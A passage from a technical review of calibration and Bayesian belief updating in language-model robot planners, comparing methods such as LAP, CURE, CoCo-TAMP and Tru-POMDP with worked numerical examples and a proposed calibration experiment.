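| Unsafe contamination rate | how often the set includes a potentially unsafe option |
| Unsafe rate | how often the robot is certain of an unsafe action |

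The overstep rate is the closest to a measure of calibration, because it compares certainty with error. But it treats certainty as yes or no, so confidences of 0.6 and 0.99 count the same if both lead to a single option.

The planner received a correct list of objects in all but 20 kitchen scenarios. In those 20, LLaVA wrote the list and sometimes invented objects. The prompt score improved every version that used it in those scenarios. Mullen and Manocha stopped at 20 because a person had to check each list and each chosen option by hand. With so few scenarios, a help rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the test can reveal a type of failure but can't measure how much of LAP's reduction in help requests remains when the list has errors. All the tasks were pick-and-place tasks, which Mullen and Manocha list as a limitation.

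### Retrieved reasoning and trained uncertainty

*Introspective Planning* improves the model's reasoning before it gives any probabilities. For each of 400 past tasks, a language model receives the right answers and explains why they are right. For each new instruction, the software finds the three past instructions closest in meaning and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new options in the same way. In one version, conformal prediction turns the model's letter probabilities into a set of options.

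The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, with 400 tasks for calibration and 200 for testing. They covered KnowNo's table and kitchen settings and a new set of 200 safety-critical scenarios. In some of these scenarios, the instruction is ambiguous but only one option is safe, as when the choice is between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. In others, the instruction is still ambiguous after the planner rules out the unsafe option, or it is clear but dangerous. Further sets contained only clear instructions, only ambiguous ones, or new scenes. The paper reports better success and safety than earlier planners, and fewer unnecessary questions when the method was combined with conformal prediction.

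This tests a wider range of behaviour than LAP's experiments did, and it distinguishes necessary questions from unnecessary ones. Unlike LAP, however, the method requires 400 past tasks with known answers in addition to those that set the threshold. It also changes the prior, so a developer could combine it with a feasibility score. The prompt score would then be partly redundant where the retrieved reasoning already covers safety.

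Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the planner as it is and train separate networks to judge its plans. Their method, CURE, feeds the instruction, the scene and the finished plan into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and reads the model's internal activations. One small network uses these activations to predict how ambiguous the task is, $A_{\text{amb}}$, and how likely the plan is to succeed, $p$.

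A further pair of networks estimates how unfamiliar the task is. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to imitate its output on known tasks. The imitation is poor for inputs unlike those it learned from, so the size of its error, $A_{\text{sim}}$, serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The overall uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - \alpha_1\,(1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

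with weights of 1, 0.6 and 30. Take a plan with $p = 0.9$ and an imitation error of 0.002. If the instruction is clear, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.16. If it is ambiguous, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.70. An imitation error of 0.04 would push even the clear case to 1.3, so $1 - U$ isn't a probability of success. Yin and colleagues themselves say that their estimates still need a further step to calibrate them to actual success rates.

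The experiments tested the method on KnowNo's table and kitchen tasks, with Llama models as planners. They measured Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and success, which is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and an area based on how success changes as the robot gets more help. For KnowNo, the confidence was the probability of the top letter.

| Method | Kitchen, correlation | Kitchen, area | Table, correlation | Table, area |
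|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introspective Planning* | 0.030 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Model states its confidence | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| KnowNo plus a question about ambiguity | 0.426 | 0.501 | – | – |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| CURE with the question about ambiguity | 0.466 | 0.547 | – | – |

The fourth row is the most directly relevant to the Bayesian correction. Its method combines KnowNo's confidence with the answer to one extra question, whether the instruction is clear enough to identify the object and the place. Without any training, it achieved about 70% of the gain in area from KnowNo to the best method in the kitchen. Like LAP, it supplements the letter probabilities with a second judgement from a language model, here a newer one than GPT-4. The extra question is about ambiguity rather than feasibility, so the result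 supports adding a second judgement in general but doesn't replicate LAP's result.

CURE's advantage over KnowNo was much larger on the tabletop tasks. Much of this may come from training, because the vague phrases in those tasks follow a few fixed patterns that a small network can learn. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their networks need data from the specific task set and generalise poorly beyond it. KnowNo's letter probabilities involved no such training, and the method normally uses them to build sets, not as a single number for the whole plan.

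The rerun of *Introspective Planning* used a different language model and judged the method by a single confidence value. It isn't a direct check on the original results, so its near-zero result may not contradict them. Yin and colleagues suggest that the method's high success rate before any help may explain the low area, since a planner that seldom fails has little room to improve with help. The correlation of 0.030 would also fit a planner that usually chooses well but whose confidence doesn't indicate which choices are wrong.

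### How far the results can be compared

Ranking LAP, *Introspective Planning* and CURE by their gains would be a mistake, even though all three draw on KnowNo's kinds of task and use KnowNo as a baseline. In the kitchen, KnowNo has an area of 0.67 according to Mullen and Manocha and 0.395 according to Yin and colleagues. The planners differ, and the two areas almost certainly measure different things, since a method with a high starting success rate could hardly score 0.005 on Mullen and Manocha's measure. CURE's gain of 0.152 and LAP's gain of 0.05 are therefore in different units. Each paper can show that its own method beat its own version of KnowNo, but a ranking would need one group to run all three methods with the same model.

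Lin and colleagues studied language-model agents more broadly, in three experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps. They measured calibration with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, which compares the agent's confidence at several points of a run with the eventual outcome. A single average over all points can hide errors that cancel out. For example, an agent may be underconfident early in a run and overconfident late, when little time remains to fix a mistake. An average over clear and ambiguous instructions can hide errors in the same way.

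Lin and colleagues found this pattern in real runs, where overconfidence appeared late and was no longer visible when they pooled the checkpoints. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, so it may add little to knowing how far along the agent is. These results don't count for or against LAP, because they concern stated confidence over long runs, whereas LAP corrects letter probabilities for a single choice. They show that researchers can measure agents' calibration at modest cost, and that a multi-step test of LAP should report calibration separately for early and late steps.

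### An experiment that would test calibration directly

One could test whether the Bayesian correction makes confidence match the success rate by collecting 1,000 new tasks in the style of KnowNo's kitchen tasks, with 400 for fitting and 600 for testing. The tasks should be new because the original ones have been public since 2023, and a recent model may have been trained on them. At the labelling speed that Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks, a person could mark the right options for all 1,000 in about four hours.

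The planner would write one list of options per task, and the software would score that same list in several ways:

- the letter probabilities alone
- the letter probabilities with a temperature fitted on the 400 tasks
- the joint scores
- the posterior
- the posterior with weights fitted on the 400 tasks

The second of these is the most important baseline. It uses no feasibility score, so if it matches the fitted posterior, a few hundred labels and one adjustable parameter work as well as the whole correction. Comparing it with the plain posterior, which needs no labels, would show how much the feasibility score helps a developer who has no labels.

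On each test task, the robot would attempt the top option without asking, even at low confidence, so that the researchers could measure how often its doubtful choices succeed. If two scores favoured different options, it would try both from the same starting scene. A person would stop any dangerous action and record it as a failure. For each attempt, the researchers would record separately whether the action was what the user wanted, whether it was possible and safe, and whether it worked, to see which of these the posterior predicts.

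With 600 tasks in ten bins of 60, the success rate in a bin near 0.8 has a standard error of 0.05. Even a perfectly calibrated planner would show an average gap of about 0.04 between confidence and success rate by chance, and the researchers should report that figure next to the measured calibration error. They should also report a measure that rewards telling easy tasks from hard ones, such as the Brier score. This is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the reported confidence and $o$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Suppose 70 of 100 actions succeed. A planner that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second planner reports 0.95 for 60 of the actions, of which 57 succeed, and 0.325 for the other 40, of which 13 succeed. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.12.

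The same data would give a fairer measure of how much help was saved if the researchers fixed each score's threshold on the 400 tasks and counted every empty set as a request for help. For each type of instruction, they would report the success rate, the help rate, and the error rate when the robot acted without help. Running the tests once with a correct list of objects and once with the list from the robot's camera would show how much of any improvement depends on perfect perception.

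## Updating beliefs as new observations arrive

LAP scores each option once, using one list of objects, and the robot then acts or asks. But a robot that can't find a coffee cup can also look behind the cereal box, open the dishwasher or talk with the user for a while. Each may provide evidence that should change the probabilities. To use that evidence in later decisions, the robot needs probabilities for states of the world, such as where the cup is, as well as for its next action.

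Roboticists describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and a reward for each action in each state. It also has a *transition model* $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and an *observation model* $Z(o \mid s', a)$, which is the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Because the robot can't observe the state directly, it keeps a *belief* $b$, which assigns a probability to every state.

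After each action, a Bayesian filter updates the belief in two steps. It predicts how the action has changed the world, then corrects the prediction with the new observation:

$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, \bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar{b}(s'')}$$

The correction step applies Bayes' theorem with the predicted belief as the prior. The result becomes the starting belief for the next step, so the robot doesn't have to store its old observations.

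### Failing to see a cup

Suppose a cup is either on the kitchen counter, with probability 0.7, or on the living-room table, with probability 0.3. The robot looks at the counter, but boxes hide 40% of it, and the software detects no cup. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, give likelihoods for this situation:

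$$P(\text{no detection} \mid \text{cup on the counter}) = (1 - v) + v\,p_{\text{fn}}$$

$$P(\text{no detection} \mid \text{cup elsewhere}) = 1 - v\,p_{\text{fp}}$$

Here $v$ is the visible share of the counter, $p_{\text{fn}}$ is the chance of missing a visible cup, and $p_{\text{fp}}$ is the chance of reporting a cup that isn't there. Kim and colleagues set both error rates to 0.01. The robot then moves to where it can see the whole counter and again detects no cup.

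| Step | Counter | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before looking | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of no detection, 60% visible | 0.406 | 0.994 |
| Belief after the first look | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood of no detection, all visible | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Belief after the second look | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After the first look, LAP's context score for "pick up the cup" would have been zero. The filter instead leaves the two places about equally likely, which is a good reason to look again.

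The prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged here because the cup does not move between the two looks. If an hour then passes, there might be a 20% chance that someone has moved the cup to the other place. The prediction step would then raise the probability that the cup is on the counter from 0.01 to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.21, so the counter would be worth checking again.

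The filter treats each look as new evidence, even when it isn't. If the robot takes its second picture from the same spot as the first, the boxes hide the same 40% and the picture adds almost no information. The formula would still lower the counter's probability from 0.49 to 0.28, which again counts the same evidence twice.

### A prior from common sense

CoCo-TAMP, the system Kim and colleagues built around this observation model, gets its starting belief the way KnowNo gets its confidence. It prompts GPT-4o to choose where an object such as a toaster is likely to be from a list of rooms labeled with letters. The probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the letters become the prior over rooms, and a similar question gives the prior over surfaces.

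The system also learns from other objects. A language model describes what each object is for, and the software turns the descriptions into embeddings and measures their similarity. If two objects have similarity $m$, between 0 and 1, and the home has $R$ rooms, the system assumes that they are in the same room with probability

$$m + \frac{1-m}{R}$$

If an apple and a banana have a similarity of 0.6 in a home with two rooms, the probability that they are in the same room is 0.8. With perfect detection, the system is then four times as likely to find the banana in the kitchen if the apple is there too. Finding the banana there therefore raises the probability that the apple is in the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.8. The system ignores such evidence for objects like light switches, which are all over a home.

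Kim and colleagues simulated 50 homes in each of six layouts, from four rooms with eight surfaces to eight rooms with 32. CoCo-TAMP cut planning and execution time by an average of 62.7% compared with a baseline that started with equal probabilities and learned nothing from other objects. A real robot moving an apple in a mock apartment took 100 seconds instead of 365, a cut of 72.6%. With evidence from other objects but without the language model's prior, it took 112 seconds, so the prior saved only 12 seconds. The simulated homes also favour the method somewhat, because their objects come from a dataset of common-sense placements.

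In another version, GPT-4o itself updated the belief. It received the current belief and the latest observation, and the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters became the new belief. In five homes where objects were in random places, this version exceeded the limit of 100 replans three times, while the versions with a filter always finished.

The filter's advantage is less clear in ordinary homes. Kim and colleagues write that updating by the language model alone took longer than the baseline, but their table shows it took less time on average in all six layouts. When both versions started from the language model's prior, the full system with the filter was faster on average in every layout, but the difference was clear in only one.

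CoCo-TAMP uses a likelihood that allows for occlusion, so failing to see an object in a location doesn't reduce the probability that it is there to zero. The method requires a map of the rooms and surfaces and manually chosen error rates, and it assumes that objects stay in place. The experiments measured time and the number of replans, but not calibration.

### Keeping the belief outside the language model

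*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) completely separates belief updating from action selection. Ordinary code runs the Bayesian filter, and the language model picks an action using only the current belief, given as a list of states with probabilities. The model never receives the record of past actions and observations. Two records that support the same belief can be worded differently, and the wording may affect the model's choice.

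Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that such a system depends on the past only through the belief, and that the best policy using only the belief is as good as the best policy using the full record. The proof doesn't show that a language model will pick good actions from a correct belief.

One test of this used the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door after one report has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. Two matching reports raise the belief in the reported position to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected value to about 6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one report.

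With the filter, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times per game on average and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games (95%). Without it, GPT-4o was tested in two setups, receiving only the latest report or keeping its own belief in words. In each, it always opened a door after the first report and succeeded in 32 of 40 games (80%). The size of the gain is uncertain because the version with the filter succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%) in a separate run with the same settings.

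Chattopadhayay and Halder also scored the belief itself, which few of these studies do. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for both doors, so a 50:50 belief scores 0.5.

| Version | Success rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from the filter | 95% | 0.234 |
| Latest report only | 80% | 0.325 |
| Belief in words | 80% | 0.500 |

These scores are little help in judging which method produces better-calibrated beliefs. A belief of 0.85 that is right in 32 of 40 games scores exactly 0.325, so the middle row matches the Bayesian posterior after one report. The last row is the score of a 50:50 belief, and Chattopadhayay and Halder also substitute that belief when they can't extract probabilities from the text. The filter's better score probably comes from the extra listening. Its observation model also contained the true accuracy of the reports, so its beliefs were calibrated by construction.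 A home robot would have only an estimate of how often its detector misses a cup.

In a larger task, a simulated network intrusion with 64 possible states, the confidence intervals for the reward overlapped heavily. The filter's Brier score was 0.908, worse than the 0.880 with the latest report only and the 0.779 for the belief in words. The abstract mentions six comparison methods, ten ablations and a replication on an open model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the methods, three of the ablations and no replication.

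With this design, the language model doesn't have to update probabilities, which it may do badly. However, someone must list every state in advance and supply both the transition and the observation model. The prediction step also takes time that grows with the square of the number of states. This is manageable for two doors, but ten objects that could each be in any of 20 places have 20¹⁰ possible arrangements, or about ten trillion.

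### Adding hypotheses when the old ones fail

A planner can avoid listing every state by keeping a sample of weighted guesses, called particles. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the particles. Each particle is a complete hypothesis about what the user wants and where the relevant objects are, so one belief covers both.

The language model builds these hypotheses as a tree. It proposes sets of objects that might satisfy the instruction, a destination for each object, and likely locations for the objects that the robot can't see. A particle's weight is the product of the confidences along its branch, rescaled so that all weights sum to 1.

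Suppose a user wants to serve wine, and the language model gives 0.6 to wine glasses and 0.4 to tumblers. It thinks the wine glasses are in the cabinet (0.7) or the dishwasher (0.3), and gives 0.5 to each place for the tumblers. The weights, with these invented numbers, are:

| Hypothesis | Weight | After finding neither in the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| wine glasses in the cabinet | 0.42 | 0 |
| wine glasses in the dishwasher | 0.18 | 0.47 |
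| tumblers in the cabinet | 0.20 | 0 |
| tumblers in the dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The likelihood in Tru-POMDP is 1 if a particle matches what the robot sees and 0 if it doesn't. An empty cabinet therefore removes two hypotheses, and rescaling the probabilities of the other two gives the last column. The observation also lowers the probability that the user wants wine glasses from 0.60 to 0.47, even though it only shows where things are.

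The surviving weight before rescaling, here 0.38, is the probability that the old belief gave to the observation. If it falls below a threshold, for which Tang and colleagues give 0.3 as an example, the language model proposes new hypotheses based on everything that has happened so far. With a surviving weight of $w$, the new belief is

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{surviving}} + (1 - w)\, b_{\text{LLM}}$$

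If the hypotheses that survive a new observation hold 0.2 of the probability, ordinary Bayesian updating would rescale their total to 1. Tru-POMDP leaves it at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to new hypotheses. This isn't strictly Bayesian, but it allows the robot to recover when the right answer was missing from its list, which reweighting alone can't do. A low surviving total is a sign that the right answer may be missing, as is a very small sum of joint scores in LAP.

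The experiments covered 300 rearrangement tasks in five simulated kitchens with up to 29 closed cupboards, drawers and appliances. All the planners used GPT-4.1. ReAct and Reflexion, in which the language model chose each action directly, succeeded on fewer than 20% of tasks with three or more unknown objects. Better descriptions of the task raised their success rate to around 40%. Another planner, which called the language model repeatedly during its search, exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task. Tru-POMDP succeeded more often than any of the others and used the fewest tokens.

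In ablation tests, keeping only the most likely hypothesis reduced performance substantially. Replacing the filter with a new set of hypotheses at every step hurt performance on the hardest tasks and made planning take up to three times as long. The worst version gave the belief to the language model and had it choose the next action instead of searching through possible futures. The Belief-State Engine also relies on the language model for this choice, so it may have the same weakness.

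Tru-POMDP assumes perfect perception and actions that always work. If a real camera missed one glass, the planner would delete the correct hypothesis, and the robot would have to wait for the language model to propose it again. The simulation also gives the planner information that a home robot may lack, such as which objects have already reached the right place and which attempted goals were wrong. Tang and colleagues measured success, reward, steps, planning time and tokens, but not calibration.

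### The user's reply as evidence

A user's reply can update a belief in the same way as a picture. KnowNo lets the user pick an option from a list, but people also say things like "I'd like something sweet". *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) treats such an utterance as evidence about the user's goal. A language model plays the part of a person with a given goal, and the probability it assigns to the user's words is the likelihood for that goal. That request should be more probable from a person who wants cocoa than from one who wants noodles.

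Estimating the probability of a user's reply under each possible goal gives the likelihood that Bayes' theorem requires, whereas a feasibility score is only a substitute for it. Suppose a robot has a belief of 0.59 that the user wants the mug and 0.17 that they want the cup, asks which one they mean, and hears "not the tall one". If someone who wants the mug would give this reply with probability 0.001 and someone who wants the cup with probability 0.03, multiplying each belief by its likelihood gives 0.00059 for the mug and 0.0051 for the cup. Leaving the other options aside, the cup's posterior is about 0.90. Whole sentences always have tiny probabilities, but the sentence is the same under both goals, so its length doesn't favour either.

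A long reply can still make the result overconfident. If the role-play makes each token 10% too probable under one goal, a 20-token reply inflates the odds of that goal by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7.

Ma and colleagues also include an "unspecified" goal, for which the language model simulates a person with no stated goal. If someone says "I'd like something refreshing" and the list of goals contains only cocoa and noodles, those words should be most probable under the unspecified goal. The system then proposes new goals. Including the unspecified goal gives "an option not listed here" its own likelihood, whereas LAP would need a value chosen by hand.

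The method was developed for open-ended conversation and requires a language-model query for every goal after every reply. It also needs the probabilities of the user's words, which are unavailable through some commercial interfaces. Ma and colleagues tested it in a text-based grocery task and a simulated home, comparing it with versions that lacked explicit goals or probabilities. Language models played the users, so the replies may have fitted the likelihoods better than real people's would. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method can track a wide range of goals, but this does not establish that its probabilities are calibrated.

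### Choosing which fact to find out

Before it can use a reply, the robot needs a good question. BIRD, the system in which Feng and colleagues combine factors behind a yes-or-no decision, offers a way to find one. A language model writes sentences about situations that favour each outcome and summarises them as factors, each with a few possible values. For a new situation, it then judges which values the description implies. With $f$ for one combination of factor values and $C$ for the situation, the probability of an outcome $O$ is

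$$P(O \mid C) = \sum_{f} P(O \mid f) \prod_{j} P(f_j \mid C)$$

A value that the situation implies gets a probability of 1. If a factor is unknown, all its values are equally likely.

A robot must decide whether the dirty plate from the earlier example belongs in the dishwasher. Suppose the sauce on the plate alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, while the dishwasher's contents alone give it 0.6 if the machine is empty and 0.3 if it is full of clean dishes. BIRD's formula combines these into 0.93 for an empty machine and 0.79 for a full one. If the robot has seen the sauce but hasn't opened the dishwasher, it uses the average, 0.86. If it then finds clean dishes inside, the probability falls to 0.79. Unlike a single letter probability, this calculation shows which missing fact could change the decision.

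BIRD turns the most important missing factor into a yes-or-no question. In 250 comparisons, people preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time and the language model's own question 32.8% of the time, and found the two equally useful in the rest.

Feng and colleagues evaluated the probabilities using 350 pairs of situations that supported the same outcome. People judged which situation in each pair supported the outcome more strongly, or whether they were equal. Each method had to assign a probability to each situation separately, and the resulting order had to match the human judgement.

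| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| Token probabilities, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 | 0.228 and 0.269 |
| GPT-4, stated after reasoning | 0.289 |
| GPT-4, comparing both situations at once | 0.540 |
| BIRD, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 | 0.592 and 0.588 |

The F1 score combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. GPT-4 did much better when it could compare the situations directly, so much of BIRD's advantage comes from keeping separate estimates consistent. This consistency is useful for a robot that has to compare its current confidence with a fixed threshold.

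With Llama 3.1, BIRD's decisions scored about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than those from ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three benchmarks. With Llama 2, they scored higher on one benchmark and lower on two. These comparisons exclude situations in which BIRD could not match any factor and returned "unknown".

BIRD handles only two outcomes at a time and needs a fresh set of judgements from the language model for each new kind of decision. Its evaluation tested the order of the probabilities but did not test their calibration.

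### Estimated rewards in place of a likelihood

None of these methods learns from the outcomes of the robot's past actions. Reinforcement learning does, by training a value function $Q(s, a)$ like the one SayCan uses. Because this function predicts future reward, it can favour opening a fridge to get the right drink several steps later. A score for immediate feasibility can't account for that later benefit.

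Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, combine this function with a language model's distribution over actions:

$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} p_{\text{LLM}}(a' \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

The exponential serves as the likelihood that an action belongs to a successful plan. The language model usually proposes five actions, and the software picks one at random, favoring those with higher values. Lowering the constant $\alpha$ gives the values more weight. Suppose the prior is 0.7 for going to the table and 0.3 for opening the fridge, with values of 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of opening the fridge is then 0.44 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.83 when it is 0.25. A developer chooses $\alpha$ to make learning work well, so these probabilities need not match how often the actions succeed.

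The experiments used text games. In one type of household task from ALFWorld, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the software learned from recorded attempts. It reached an average reward of 0.80 with the language model's proposals and 0.03 without them, while the language model alone reached 0.19. On tasks the software hadn't trained on, the combination's average fell to 0.46, and the language model alone reached 0.04.

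With a language-model prior, about 1,000 recorded steps in a cooking game were enough to reach a reward of 1.01. Learning without the language model reached only 0.32 after 12,000 steps, but with 24,000 steps it reached 1.33, compared with 1.31 with the prior. The prior therefore reduces the data needed but does not raise the eventual reward. This partly answers Mullen and Manocha's objection that value functions are too hard to train for a home, although Yan and colleagues worked only with text and a finite list of actions. They measured reward and did not test calibration.
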